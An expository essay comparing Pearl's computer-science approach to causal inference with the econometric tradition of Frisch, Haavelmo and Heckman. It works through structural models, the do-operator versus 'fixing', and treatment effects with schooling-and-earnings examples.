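# How causal inference in computer science differs from causal inference in econometrics

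## What does each tradition mean by a causal model?

Causal inference is the attempt to work out, from data and assumptions about how the data arose, what would happen to one quantity if someone changed another. Mathematical theories of it have developed in both computer science and econometrics, the branch of economics that applies statistical methods to economic data. The computer science tradition developed within artificial intelligence research, around the work of Judea Pearl. The econometric tradition goes back to Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo in the 1930s and 1940s.

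Both traditions start from a system of equations in which each equation gives one variable as a function of its causes. Computer scientists represent the system as a diagram of arrows and ask how much they can conclude from it without assuming a form for the equations. Economists use the equations to model people's choices and markets, and use economic theory to narrow down the equations' form.

### Schooling, ability and earnings

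People with a college degree earn more, on average, than people without one. College may cause some of that gap, and some may come from ability, which here means the mix of talent and drive that employers pay for but surveys don't measure. People with more ability go to college more often, and they would earn more than others even if they didn't go. A variable like ability, which affects both the treatment (schooling) and the outcome (earnings), is called a confounder.

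Let T equal 1 for a person with a degree and 0 for a person without, let Y stand for annual earnings, and let A stand for ability. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* grades education in six steps, from no high school to a doctorate; two are enough here.) Then:

```
T ← g(A, U₁)
Y ← f(T, A, U₂)
```

The form of the functions g and f is not yet specified. U₁ is every other influence on getting a degree, such as an illness at eighteen or living near a campus, and U₂ is every other influence on pay, such as luck in finding a first employer. Suppose that A, U₁ and U₂ are unrelated to one another. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) starts from nearly the same two equations, with socio-economic circumstances in place of ability.

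These are structural equations. Each describes how a variable's causes produce it, and each should still hold when somebody changes those causes from outside. If a government handed out degrees by lottery, g would no longer describe who gets one, but f would still describe how schooling and ability determine earnings. Frisch called this property autonomy, and Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, treat it as central to causal analysis.

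A structural equation also has a direction, from cause to effect. Suppose each year of schooling adds $3,000 to a base salary of $20,000, so earnings = 20,000 + 3,000 × years. Algebra lets us rearrange this as years = (earnings − 20,000) / 3,000, which is true of the same people. But the rearranged equation makes no sense as a causal claim, because a pay rise does not add a year to anyone's past schooling. Computer scientists mark the direction with an arrow borrowed from programming languages, in which a line of code assigns a value to the variable on its left. Economists mostly keep the equality sign and expect the reader to know which side is the effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) points out that the inverted equation is still useful for prediction. Variation in an effect partly reflects variation in its cause, so a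 person's salary is a clue to their schooling.

The U terms look like the error terms of a regression, and econometricians usually call them that. The name is confusing because a regression error is whatever remains after the analyst has fitted a line, while U₂ in a structural equation stands for actual causes of earnings, which were at work before anyone collected data. Hünermund and Bareinboim therefore avoid the phrase "error term" and speak of background factors. The economists Heckman and Pinto complain of the same confusion.

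Turning the equations into a causal graph is mechanical. Take each variable on the left of an equation, and draw an arrow into it from every variable on the right:

```
        A  (ability, unobserved)
      ↙   ↘
    T  →  Y
```

The drawing is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A and T are the parents of Y, and Y is their child. Ancestors and descendants are linked in the same way, but through any number of arrows. U₁ and U₂ each affect only one variable, so by convention they are left out of the drawing. Since ability (A) is unobserved, many graphs omit it too and connect T and Y with a dashed two-headed arc, which represents an unmeasured common cause.

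The graph contains much less information than the equations. It shows only which variables directly affect which, so a model in which ability adds a fixed sum to everyone's pay has the same three arrows as a model in which ability only raises the odds of a high salary. The analyst makes the strong assumptions by leaving arrows out. If the analyst adds tuition fees, Z, with an arrow into T and none into Y, they are assuming that fees change earnings only by changing who goes to college. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.

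### The structural causal model

Pearl's general framework, the structural causal model or SCM, is an object with four parts, M = ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define them this way:

- U is a set of background variables, also called exogenous, whose values come from outside the model.
- V = {V₁, …, Vₙ} is a set of endogenous variables, whose values come from other variables in the model.
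- F = {f₁, …, fₙ} is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable. Each function takes the parents of Vᵢ and some of the background variables and returns a value: vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).
- P(u) is a probability distribution over the background variables.

In the schooling example, U contains A, U₁ and U₂, V contains T and Y, and F contains g and f. P(u) gives the share of the population with each combination of ability and circumstances. All the randomness in the model comes from P(u), because the functions determine the degree and the earnings once every background variable has a value. A particular setting u therefore describes one person, or a class of people whom Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, sees no need to tell apart.

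Strictly, only endogenous variables count as parents under this definition, so ability here is a background variable that two equations share. Heckman and Pinto describe the same situation differently, by giving the unobserved confounder its own equation and making all error terms independent. This independence does not restrict their models, because they can always represent dependence between two errors by adding another unobserved variable.

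Anyone who knew all four parts could compute the answer to any causal question about T and Y. In the social sciences nobody knows them, so Hünermund and Bareinboim assume that some SCM generated the data and ask the analyst to specify only its graph.

### What an economist adds

For an economist, leaving g unspecified discards knowledge about how people choose whether to study. They base that choice partly on the earnings that the second equation describes. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, calls modelling this choice a distinctive feature of the econometric approach.

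The usual starting point is a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy. Each person has two potential incomes, Y(1) with a degree and Y(0) without, and in the simplest version takes the degree if Y(1) is larger. The generalized Roy model, which Heckman and Pinto use as their leading example, brings in costs:

```
T = 1 if Y(1) − Y(0) > C, and T = 0 otherwise
```

C can include tuition and psychic costs, such as a dislike of exams. C may depend on something like a subsidy, which shifts the choice and affects earnings only through it. If the subsidy is also unrelated to ability and the other unobserved confounders, it is an instrument.

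A computer scientist could put this rule into an SCM as one particular g, but an arrow from A to T cannot express everything in the rule. The rule lets the analyst learn from refusals, because someone who turns down a degree that would have paid off must have faced a high cost or expected a smaller gain. It also lets the analyst model how policies affect choices. Governments seldom assign schooling to people, but they change its price and let families decide, as Mexico did when its PROGRESA programme paid families to keep children in school. Finally, the rule requires the analyst to separate what people knew when they chose from how things turned out. None of this assumes that people are perfectly rational or fully informed, and Heckman and Pinto call the charge that it does a caricature.

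Economic theory can restrict the equations further. An economist might assume that a larger subsidy never discourages anyone from attending college (monotonicity), that the unobserved influences on pay enter as a separate added term (separability), or that they follow a normal distribution. A structural econometric model is a system of equations that economic theory has restricted in these ways. Hünermund and Bareinboim prefer to start with nonparametric models, which assume nothing about the form of the equations or the distribution of the unobserved variables, and to add such restrictions only after learning all they can from the weaker assumptions.

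### Observing a degree and setting one

An employer who learns that an applicant has a degree will revise her estimates of how much the applicant can earn and how able he is, because abler people more often hold degrees. If a government instead picked people at random and put them through college, their schooling would change and their earnings might too, but their ability before college would not, and their attendance would reveal nothing about it. Heckman and Pinto make the general point that conditioning on a value of T, which means looking only at people who have that value, usually changes the distribution of T's causes, while setting T from outside does not.

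Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to x. P(y | T = 1) is the probability of earnings y among people who have degrees, and P(y | do(T = 1)) is the probability of y if everybody received one. To get the second from the model, we replace T ← g(A, U₁) with T ← 1, leave f and P(u) unchanged, and compute the distribution of Y. The idea of simulating a policy by altering one equation goes back to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo.

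The altered model also yields each person's potential outcomes. Pearl defines the potential outcome of person u as the solution for Y in the altered model when the background variables keep the values they have for u. In the example Y(1) = f(1, A, U₂) and Y(0) = f(0, A, U₂). Everyone has both, but the data contain only one of them, Y(1) for graduates and Y(0) for the rest. Researchers therefore mostly aim at averages, of which two will recur:

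- The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean effect over the whole population.
- The effect on the treated is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], the mean effect over those who actually took the treatment.

The effect on the treated can differ from the average treatment effect when people choose whether to be treated. Suppose a degree would raise annual earnings by $12,000 for half the population and lower them by $4,000 for the other half, and everyone chooses the option that earns them more. The effect on the treated is then $12,000, and the average treatment effect is $4,000. The effect on the treated helps us judge whether college has been worth it for those who went, while the average treatment effect is relevant to a plan to send everybody.

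The effect on the treated also depends on the mean of Y(0) among people with T = 1, which is what graduates would have earned on average without their degrees. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, seeing, doing and imagining, and this question belongs to imagining because it sets a hypothetical against what actually happened. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, show the gap between doing and imagining with a coin toss. A player is offered $10,000 for a correct call, says heads and loses. Calling heads is as good as calling tails on average, so the effect of doing one and not the other is zero, but this player would have won $10,000 by calling tails on this toss.

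Writing Y(1) as one number per person implicitly assumes that a person's earnings with a degree don't depend on how they got it, whether by choice, by lottery or, in Heckman's example, at gunpoint. It also assumes that those earnings don't depend on how many other people have degrees. Sending everyone to college could easily break the second condition, since a large increase in graduates may lower what employers pay for a degree. Heckman calls this combined assumption policy invariance and cites evidence against it.

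### Defining, identifying, estimating

Heckman separates a causal study into three tasks. The first is to define the causal quantity, which requires a theory but no data. The second is identification, which uses mathematics to establish whether unlimited data would reveal that quantity under the stated assumptions. The third is to estimate the quantity from an actual sample, which introduces sampling error. Pearl makes the same distinctions and adds implementation.

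An example from Heckman and Pinto shows why definition comes before the rest. In the equation Y = βT + U, Y is earnings, T is schooling, and U is everything else that affects earnings. T and U may be independent, as in a lottery for college places. They may share a cause, such as family wealth. U may affect T, as when able people enrol, or T may affect U, as when college makes people abler. In all four cases, β is the change in earnings when schooling changes and U stays fixed. But ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, recovers β in general only in the first case. So β is well defined even when it can't be recovered from the data.

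Hünermund and Bareinboim give a formal test for identification. A causal quantity is identifiable from a graph and a distribution of observed data if any two models that fit the graph and produce that distribution give the same value for the quantity. The effect of college on earnings fails this test when ability is unobserved. Suppose that in one model college raises everybody's pay by $20,000 and ability has no effect, while in another college has no effect, but high ability raises pay by $20,000 and exactly the people with high ability enrol. Even a complete census of degrees and earnings would look the same under both models, so identifying the effect requires further assumptions or measurements of other variables rather than a larger sample.

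### Who belongs where

The computer-science tradition includes Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his co-authors, among them Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University. The econometric tradition runs from Frisch and Haavelmo through Jacob Marschak to James Heckman of the University of Chicago, who names all three as mentors in an *Interview with James Heckman*, and to his co-author Rodrigo Pinto, also at UCLA. Paul Hünermund works across the two traditions. He wrote with Bareinboim, teaches at a business school and addresses economists.

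Statisticians developed a third approach, potential outcomes, which has at least as much influence on applied work as either of the other two. Jerzy Neyman introduced it for randomized experiments in 1923, Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974, and James Robins later extended it to treatments that vary over time. Guido Imbens, an economist, wrote a textbook on the approach with Rubin. Its users start with Y(0) and Y(1) rather than deriving them from equations, and they treat causal inference as a missing data problem because one of the two is always unobserved. They state assumptions about the potential outcomes directly, whereas Pearl would draw a graph and Heckman would model the choice of schooling. For instance, they might assume that among people with the same measured characteristics, who gets the degree is as good as random.

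## Where did the two traditions come from, and when did they part?

Pearl and Heckman trace their work to the same few papers, mostly by economists and mostly written between 1938 and 1960. Over the next three decades, most econometricians lost interest in the causal meaning of their equations. Computer scientists took up the subject around 1990 using graphs, and the two traditions have been separate since.

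### Path diagrams and autonomy

The geneticist Sewall Wright was the first person to draw causes as arrows and calculate with them. In 1920 he published a diagram of how heredity and environment produce the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He attached a number to each arrow and worked out the correlations that the diagram implied.

Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, credits Wright with inventing instrumental variables in 1928 to help economists measure how supply and demand respond to price. The method appeared in an appendix to a book on tariffs by his father, the economist Philip Wright, and historians have argued over which of them wrote the appendix. The method applies to an equation y = bx + u in which x and u are correlated, so regressing y on x gives the wrong b. If a third variable z is correlated with x but not with u, then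 the covariance of z with y is b times the covariance of z with x, and dividing the first covariance by the second gives b.

Economists eventually adopted instrumental variables but not causal diagrams. Chen and Pearl (2013) report in *Regression and Causation* that generations of economists dismissed graphs, under the name "path analysis", as informal or heuristic.

The economists' own tradition began with a dispute about business cycles. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, had fitted a system of equations to economic data for the League of Nations, which presented the result as a statistical test of business cycle theories. Frisch replied in a memorandum, *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938). He called Tinbergen's work perhaps the most important advance in the field for years, but denied that it tested any theory. He objected that Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted that his fitted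 curves were the same kind of relation as those in economic theory.

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) took the word "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, a driver can find a precise relation between the gas pedal's position and the car's top speed. That relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't show how the car works, and it fails as soon as some part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are far more autonomous, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others.

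Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of the structures that an economy could conceivably have. If an economist combines two relations into a third, the new one can't be more autonomous than the two it came from, and it is usually less so. An economist needs knowledge of how the economy works to identify the original relations, because mathematics alone isn't enough.

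### Haavelmo's two equations

Haavelmo had been Frisch's assistant since 1933. He was on a study visit to the United States when Germany occupied Norway in 1940, and he stayed. In January 1943 he published *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*, which contains a pair of equations of this form:

```
y = ax + ε₁
x = by + ε₂
```

We can read y as consumption and x as income. People with more income spend more, and one household's spending is another's income. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ stand for all other influences. Suppose they are unrelated to each other and have the same variance.

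Unless b is zero, a differs from the regression slope, which is the average difference in consumption between years whose incomes differ by one unit. They differ because income and ε₁ move together. If households go on a spending spree, ε₁ rises and consumption with it, and the second equation then raises income. Solving the two equations gives a regression slope of (a + b)/(1 + b²). If a and b are both 0.5, the slope is 0.8.

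Haavelmo then explained what the theoretical equations mean by turning from passive prediction to government planning. If somebody sets x from outside, the second equation no longer determines x, so x stops moving with ε₁. A one-unit increase in x now raises y by a, which is 0.5. In Pearl's notation, a is the slope of E[Y | do(x)], and 0.8 is the slope of E[Y | X = x]. Pearl points out that an economist can write a model one equation at a time, because the causal meaning of a depends only on the first equation. The regression slope depends on both equations, since its formula includes b.

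So the coefficient gets its meaning from an experiment that the modeller imagines. Haavelmo generalized the point in 1944. He wrote that mathematics becomes economics when its author has in mind an experiment "which we could at least imagine arranging" to measure the quantities in the theory. Economists can seldom carry out the experiment, and he called them "rather passive" observers of the economy. He also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much y would change if the factor changed by a given amount, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset is due to the factor. A tax can have a large potential influence but no factual influence if no government changed it during the years in the data.

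The 1943 article ends with a policy example. Three equations determine consumption, private investment and income, with income equal to the sum of the other two. The government then decides to hold income at a chosen level. Haavelmo keeps the equations for consumption and investment and changes only the income equation, adding a term for government expenditure that adjusts to whatever consumers and investors do.

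As an invented example, suppose households spend 60 plus 0.6 of their income, private investment is 100, and the government holds income at 500. Consumption is then 360, and the government has to spend 40. If households become cautious and spend 10 less, the government spends 10 more and income stays at 500. To predict average consumption under the policy, we only need to put 500 into the consumption equation. A regression line fitted to earlier years would be too steep, because years of unusually high consumption were also years of high income. Haavelmo thought his procedure "only natural", since the government was now performing the kind of experiment the economist had in mind when writing the equations.

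### From altered equations to deleted arrows

Jacob Marschak became research director of the Cowles Commission, a small institute at the University of Chicago, in 1943 and studied the article soon afterwards. *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) prints the letters about it that he exchanged that summer with Haavelmo, whom he already knew well. Marschak then got Haavelmo an unpaid appointment at the Commission. In a 1941 funding request, the source of Bjerkholt's title, Marschak had distinguished predicting events nobody controls, as a meteorologist does, from estimating the effects of a government policy, as an engineer would. He warned that the two tasks often require numerically quite different coefficients. The difference mattered in practice because, as Heckman and Pinto recount, economists wanted to plan post-war policy with models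 fitted to data from the Depression.

In 1953 Herbert Simon defined causal order for systems of equations in "Causal Ordering and Identifiability", a chapter of a Cowles volume. He based the order on the sequence in which the equations can be solved. In one of his examples, the first equation contains only the weather, the second contains the weather and the wheat crop, and the third contains the crop and the price of wheat. We can solve the first alone, use the result to solve the second, and then solve the third. The order is therefore weather → crop → price, which is already a small causal graph. But rearranging the equations algebraically can change the order, so Simon argued that it has practical meaning to the extent that someone can intervene to alter particular equations separately.

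In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed "wiping out" the equation of the controlled variable, whereas Haavelmo had kept the income equation and added a term to it. Hünermund and Bareinboim credit Strotz and Wold as the first to express control this way. In the schooling example, do(T = 1) wipes out the equation for T.

In 1993 Pearl, and in the same year the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, translated this operation into graphs. Each arrow into T stands for a cause in T's equation, so wiping out the equation deletes all the arrows into T. The arrows out of T stay, because the equations for its effects still hold:

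```
   Before            After do(T = 1)

     A                     A
   ↙   ↘                     ↘
  T  →  Y             T = 1 → Y
```

In the graph on the right, ability no longer affects who has a degree, so setting T to 1 and then to 0 and comparing average earnings gives the effect of schooling. Someone who had the equations could already do this with Strotz and Wold's operation. With the graph, an analyst can represent the intervention while knowing only which variables affect which.

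Pearl asks why the Cowles economists didn't develop his methods first, since by about 1950 they had Haavelmo's interpretation of structural models and a theory of identification. He thinks they lacked two tools. The first was a definition of counterfactuals for arbitrary equations, which Pearl later supplied by solving the altered model for each person. Simon and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher came close in a 1966 paper. But without wiping out the equation for T, which records whether someone has a degree, they couldn't ask what a graduate would have earned without one, because the graduate's actual T = 1 contradicts the supposed T = 0. The second tool was d-separation, a rule for reading off a graph which variables must be independent of each other given the values of certain others.

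The second half of this explanation is more convincing than the first. Nobody had d-separation before the 1980s, and it would have been useful at Cowles because it also holds for linear simultaneous models. But Strotz and Wold's operation was in print by 1960, and Pearl's definition of counterfactuals needs little more, so lack of interest probably explains part of the delay.

### The statistical reading

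Interest in causal questions fell steeply among econometricians after the war, according to Hünermund and Bareinboim. Hoover (2012), in *Haavelmo's Reception*, finds that citations of Haavelmo began to recover only in the mid-1980s, and that most of the recovery came after he won the Nobel Prize in 1989. Some econometricians came to treat a structural model as a compact description of a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of the variables' values. Pearl blames this on the notation, because structural and regression equations look the same and no symbol marks the causal assumptions.

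In 1992, an economist and a statistician disagreed over the two readings. The economist, Arthur Goldberger, explained that in y = ax + ε, the term ax is the expected value of y "if x were fixed". The statistician, Nanny Wermuth, replied that it can't have that meaning, because ax differs from the conditional expectation E[Y | x]. In the consumption example, Goldberger's reading would give 0.5 and Wermuth's 0.8. She concluded that structural coefficients have dubious meaning. He retorted that statistics has dubious substance, and both quoted Haavelmo in support. Pearl thinks both were right. The coefficient a has no meaning as a property of the joint distribution, the only kind of meaning that statisticians then accepted.

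Chen and Pearl looked for the same confusion in six popular econometrics textbooks, published between 2000 and 2012. They put eleven questions to each book, about the problems it uses as examples, the meaning it gives to the coefficient β in Y = βX + ε, and whether it distinguishes E[Y | X] from E[Y | do(X)]. These are the results for five of the questions:

| Textbook | Gives causal problems as examples | States that the equations are causal | Equates βX with the conditional mean of Y | Explains that causal and predictive questions need different assumptions | Has separate notation for interventions |
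|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene (2012) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hill, Griffiths and Lim (2011) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy (2008) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ruud (2000) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stock and Watson (2011) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wooldridge (2009) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Chen and Pearl's ideal textbook would have "yes" in every column except the third. Hill, Griffiths and Lim begin with a city council that wants to know how much violent crime an extra million dollars of policing would prevent. They then define the slope as the change in the conditional mean, which the council can't use to answer its question. Kennedy advises econometricians to replace "cause" with "Granger-cause", which means that one series helps to predict another, but Clive Granger repeatedly said that his concept was purely predictive.

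Greene's slip is in an example about schooling. He writes earnings as a sum of terms that includes δC, where C indicates a college education, and asks whether δ measures the value of college if the rest of the model is right. He says it does not if the people who choose college would have earned more anyway. Chen and Pearl answer that δ is the value of college regardless of who chooses to go, and that the error is in the least-squares estimate of δ. When they asked Greene what β means, he replied that he was not sure how to say "exactly, precisely carved in stone, what β should be".

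Chen and Pearl wrote both the questions and the ideal answers, and they marked every book down for lacking notation of the kind Pearl promotes. But the mix-ups between β and the conditional mean don't depend on notation, and two of the textbook authors conceded the point in letters. Kennedy said he had been careless in an earlier edition, and James Stock acknowledged an oversight.

Textbooks have changed since then, though the evidence is patchy. Auld (2017), in *Causality in econometric pedagogy, 1953–2017*, surveyed 32 texts and found that causal language was still lacking. By then the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, known for their work on natural experiments, were urging teachers to put causal effects at the centre of the course. Pearl objected that Angrist and Pischke begin with favourite statistical routines and then look for control variables that would give the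 results a causal meaning, contrary to what Wright, Haavelmo and Marschak taught. Causal graphs have since entered some economists' textbooks, including Scott Cunningham's *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* and Nick Huntington-Klein's *The Effect*, both from 2021. However, these are books on causal inference, not general econometrics textbooks like those Chen and Pearl examined.

### Forgotten or reinvented?

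Heckman and Pinto agree with Pearl that economists neglected their field's founders. Heckman and Pinto write that many applied economists have "forgotten or never learned" the field's foundational work and now copy what they read in statistics and computer science journals. Pearl thinks economists are largely unaware of what Haavelmo's ideas have made possible.

Heckman and Pinto disagree with Pearl about what the computer scientists added. They describe "private languages" whose inventors did not understand econometric theory and reinvented parts of it. They had argued in an earlier paper, *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* (2013), that causal graphs in general can't handle variables that determine each other, while Haavelmo's approach extends to them naturally. Pearl replied that they had replaced his do-operator with an equivalent one called "fix", and then credited Haavelmo's approach with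 removing the limitations they had found in "do".

Economists clearly had the idea of an intervention first, and Pearl himself calls Haavelmo's step the basis of all the formalisms now in use. But the results about graphs were not a reinvention of the economists' work, because Haavelmo, Simon, and Strotz and Wold had no general rule for reading independence off a diagram, and no algorithm for deciding whether an effect in a recursive model is identifiable without assumptions about the form of the equations. The charge that economists forgot Haavelmo fits the textbooks much better than it fits Heckman. Pearl lists him among the economists who support using a model to answer every kind of causal question, as Haavelmo intended.

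## Are "fixing" and "do" the same operation?

Heckman and Pinto compared the two operations in a discussion paper in September 2013. Pearl (2013) replied that November in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"*. The journal *Econometric Theory* published the final version of Heckman and Pinto's paper online in 2014, and they repeated their main claims in 2022.

Both sides agree on what happens to an outcome when somebody gives everyone the same treatment. They disagree about questions that also involve the treatment people would have chosen for themselves, such as the effect on the treated, and about whether "do" needs special rules that "fixing" doesn't.

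### Three altered models

A small version of the schooling example, with invented numbers, makes the operations easy to compare. Let V be ability, which is high (V = 1) for half the population and low (V = 0) for the other half. Of the high-ability people, 80% get a degree (T = 1), and of the low-ability people, 20% do. Y is now hourly pay in dollars, with mean

```
E[Y | T, V] = 10 + 2T + 4V + 2TV
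```

A degree therefore raises average pay by $2 for people with low ability and $4 for people with high ability. As before, U₁ and U₂ stand for all other influences on schooling and pay, and are independent of V and of each other.

There are three ways to define what people would earn if their schooling were t:

| Model | Equation for schooling | Equation for pay |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | T ← g(V, U₁) | Y ← f(T, V, U₂) |
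| do(t) | T ← t | Y ← f(t, V, U₂) |
| Fixing T at t | T ← g(V, U₁) | Y(t) ← f(t, V, U₂) |
| Hypothetical | T ← g(V, U₁), plus a separate variable T̃ that nothing in the model affects | Y ← f(T̃, V, U₂) |

The model under do(t) no longer contains information about who would have gone to college. Fixing puts t into the pay equation but keeps g. Heckman and Pinto use the hypothetical model to express fixing in ordinary statistics. They add a copy of the treatment, T̃, which has the same possible values as T but is independent of T, V and the other background variables. Pay then depends on T̃ instead of T.

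A researcher could record whether each applicant chooses college, ignore the answer, and hand out degrees by lottery. T is the applicant's choice and T̃ is the result of the lottery.

```
  do(t)              Fixing T at t       Hypothetical model

     V                     V                    V
       ↘                 ↙   ↘                ↙   ↘
  t  →  Y(t)            T     Y(t)           T     Y  ←  T̃
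```

### Why the average effect is the same

In all three altered models, a person whose schooling is t earns f(t, V, U₂). V and U₂ also keep their original distributions. In the hypothetical model we look only at people whose T̃ equals t, but because T̃ is independent of V and U₂, those people are a random sample of the population. So, writing P_H for probabilities in the hypothetical model,

```
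P(Y = y | do(t)) = P(Y(t) = y) = P_H(Y = y | T̃ = t)
```

Half of the population has high ability, so mean pay is $15 if everybody has a degree and $12 if nobody does, and the average treatment effect is $3 by any of the three routes. Heckman and Pinto proved the equality between do and the hypothetical model for recursive models in general. Their theorem requires T̃ to replace T wherever T was a cause, and it covers the joint distribution of every variable except T.

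In the raw data, 80% of graduates have high ability, and graduates' mean pay is $16.80. Only 20% of non-graduates have high ability, and their mean pay is $10.80. The observed gap of $6.00 is twice the average effect.

Since data come from the observed model, an analyst who works in the hypothetical model has to translate its probabilities into observed ones. Heckman and Pinto use two rules for this, in which Y can be any variable other than the treatment and W is any set of other variables:

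- If Y is independent of T̃ given T and W, then P_H(Y | T̃, T = t, W) = P(Y | T = t, W).
- If Y is independent of T given T̃ and W, then P_H(Y | T̃ = t, T, W) = P(Y | T = t, W).

Both rules work because the lottery gives some applicants exactly what they chose, and their pay is determined just as it is in the observed model. If one of the two treatment variables is irrelevant, we can suppose that it equals the other and use the observed data.

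### The effect on the treated

To find the effect on the treated, we need to know what graduates would have earned without their degrees. In the hypothetical model, this is what people earn when T = 1 and T̃ = 0, meaning they chose college but lost the lottery.

Suppose the analyst has data on ability. Once we know a person's ability and lottery result T̃, their choice T doesn't help predict their pay. We can therefore drop T and use the pay of actual non-graduates, which averages $10 for low ability and $14 for high ability. The lottery doesn't affect ability, so we can also drop T̃ when we look at the ability of people who chose college, 80% of whom have high ability. Without degrees, graduates would have earned 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = $13.20 on average.

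| Quantity | Value | Operation that gives it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 16.8 − 10.8 = 6.0 | Conditioning on T in the observed model |
| Average treatment effect | 15.0 − 12.0 = 3.0 | do, fixing or the hypothetical model |
| Effect on the treated | 16.8 − 13.2 = 3.6 | Fixing or the hypothetical model, among people with T = 1 |

The effect on the treated is larger than the average effect because high-ability people gain more from a degree and are more likely to get one.

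The do-operator can't produce 3.6 in the same way. After do(T = 0), nobody has a degree, so there is no one with T = 1 to select. Heckman and Pinto (2022) describe the effect on the treated as "outside the scope" of the do-calculus. In his 2022 slides, *Do-Calculus Extract*, Heckman makes the milder claim that the calculus "does not easily define" it.

They are right about the operator itself. Suppose colleges admitted half the population by tossing a coin. Mean pay under do(T = 1) and do(T = 0) would still be $15 and $12, but the effect on the treated would fall from 3.6 to 3.0, because graduates would no longer be more able than other people. So the two do-distributions can't determine the effect on the treated by themselves. That effect also depends on who chooses college, which g describes and do(t) removes.

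Fixing, as Heckman and Pinto define it, gives the joint distribution of Y(t) and T, and "do" doesn't. This counts against Pearl's reply that the difference between the operators is "infinitesimal" and that any conclusion from "fix" also follows from "do". His claim does hold for the distribution of pay after an intervention. Pearl takes "fix" to mean randomizing the treatment and looking at the outcomes for each value. On that reading the two are equivalent, since an experimenter normally doesn't record which treatment people would have chosen.

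Pearl's better reply is that the do-calculus is only one tool in the SCM framework. The framework already defines Y(0) for each person, and the original model still gives that person's choice of schooling. To get the effect on the treated, we use the original model to find the people who choose college, use the altered models to find what each of them would earn with and without a degree, and average the differences. This definition requires nothing beyond what Pearl already needed to define a potential outcome.

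When a treatment has only two values, one line of arithmetic is enough to get from do to the effect on the treated. Half the population are graduates, and if nobody had a degree, mean pay across the whole population would be $12. Non-graduates already average $10.80 without degrees, so graduates would have to average (12 − 0.5 × 10.8) / 0.5 = $13.20 without theirs, which again gives an effect on the treated of $3.60. The analyst could take the $12 from a randomized experiment and everything else from a survey, without measuring ability.

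This shortcut fails with three or more levels of treatment because the overall mean then mixes several unknown group means. In *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (2012, dating from 2009), Shpitser and Pearl solved the general problem for a single treatment in a recursive model. They add a variable W to the graph, with the same causes as T and no effects, and ask whether the data determine P(y | w, do(t)), the distribution of the outcome among people with W = w after everybody's treatment is set to t. They proved that the effect on the treated is identifiable exactly when this quantity is, and that replacing w in the formula for this quantity with the treatment people actually took gives the formula for the effect on the treated.

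In the example, do(t) deletes the arrow from V to T but leaves the arrow from V to W:

```
     V
   ↙   ↘
  W     Y  ←  t
```

This is the graph of the hypothetical model with different labels. W, the treatment people would choose, is Heckman and Pinto's T, and t is their T̃. By 2022 Heckman and Pinto acknowledged that Shpitser and Pearl had solved the problem, but objected that the solution added "special structure" to the model. That structure is one extra variable, and the hypothetical model also adds one.

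The formulas also agree. If V accounts for all the confounding, Shpitser and Pearl show that the distribution of the outcome under t, among people who actually took t′, is

```
Σᵥ P(y | t, v) P(v | t′)
```

With t = 0 and t′ = 1 this is the calculation that gave $13.20.

Shpitser and Pearl also found a limit that holds in either notation. They give a graph for which the data determine the effect of do(x) but not the effect on the treated. Suppose patients take different doses of a serum. The data may determine what would happen if every patient took 30 units, but not what would happen if only those now on 20 units went up to 30, because patients with low levels may respond differently. A policy of adding ten units to everyone's current dose depends on effects of the second kind, one for each starting dose, so an analyst can't evaluate it as a simple case of do(x).

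### Changing one link at a time

Heckman and Pinto also object that "do" sets a variable for all of its effects at once. Suppose a degree raises pay both directly and by helping people into professional jobs. The graph has an arrow from the degree, T, to pay, Y, and a path T → M → Y, where M shows whether a person has a professional job. Heckman and Pinto isolate the effect through jobs by replacing T with T̃ only in the equation for M, and the direct effect by replacing it only in the equation for Y.

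Suppose a degree adds $2 to hourly pay directly and raises the chance of a professional job from 30% to 80%, and that such a job adds $6. The effect through jobs is 0.5 × $6 = $3, so the total effect is $5. Comparing do(T = 1) with do(T = 0), where T = 1 means having a degree, gives only the total.

In 2001 Pearl had written about direct and indirect effects, a topic called mediation, and his reply lists it among the problems that SCM counterfactuals already cover. The analyst solves the model with T = 1 to find M(1), the job each person would have with a degree, then puts that job into the pay equation with T = 0. This gives Y(0, M(1)), the pay of somebody without a degree who has the job that a degree would have brought them. Subtracting Y(0, M(0)) and averaging gives the same $3. Heckman and Pinto's version is easier to understand because the graph shows which link has changed, but it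 doesn't give a quantity that Pearl's can't.

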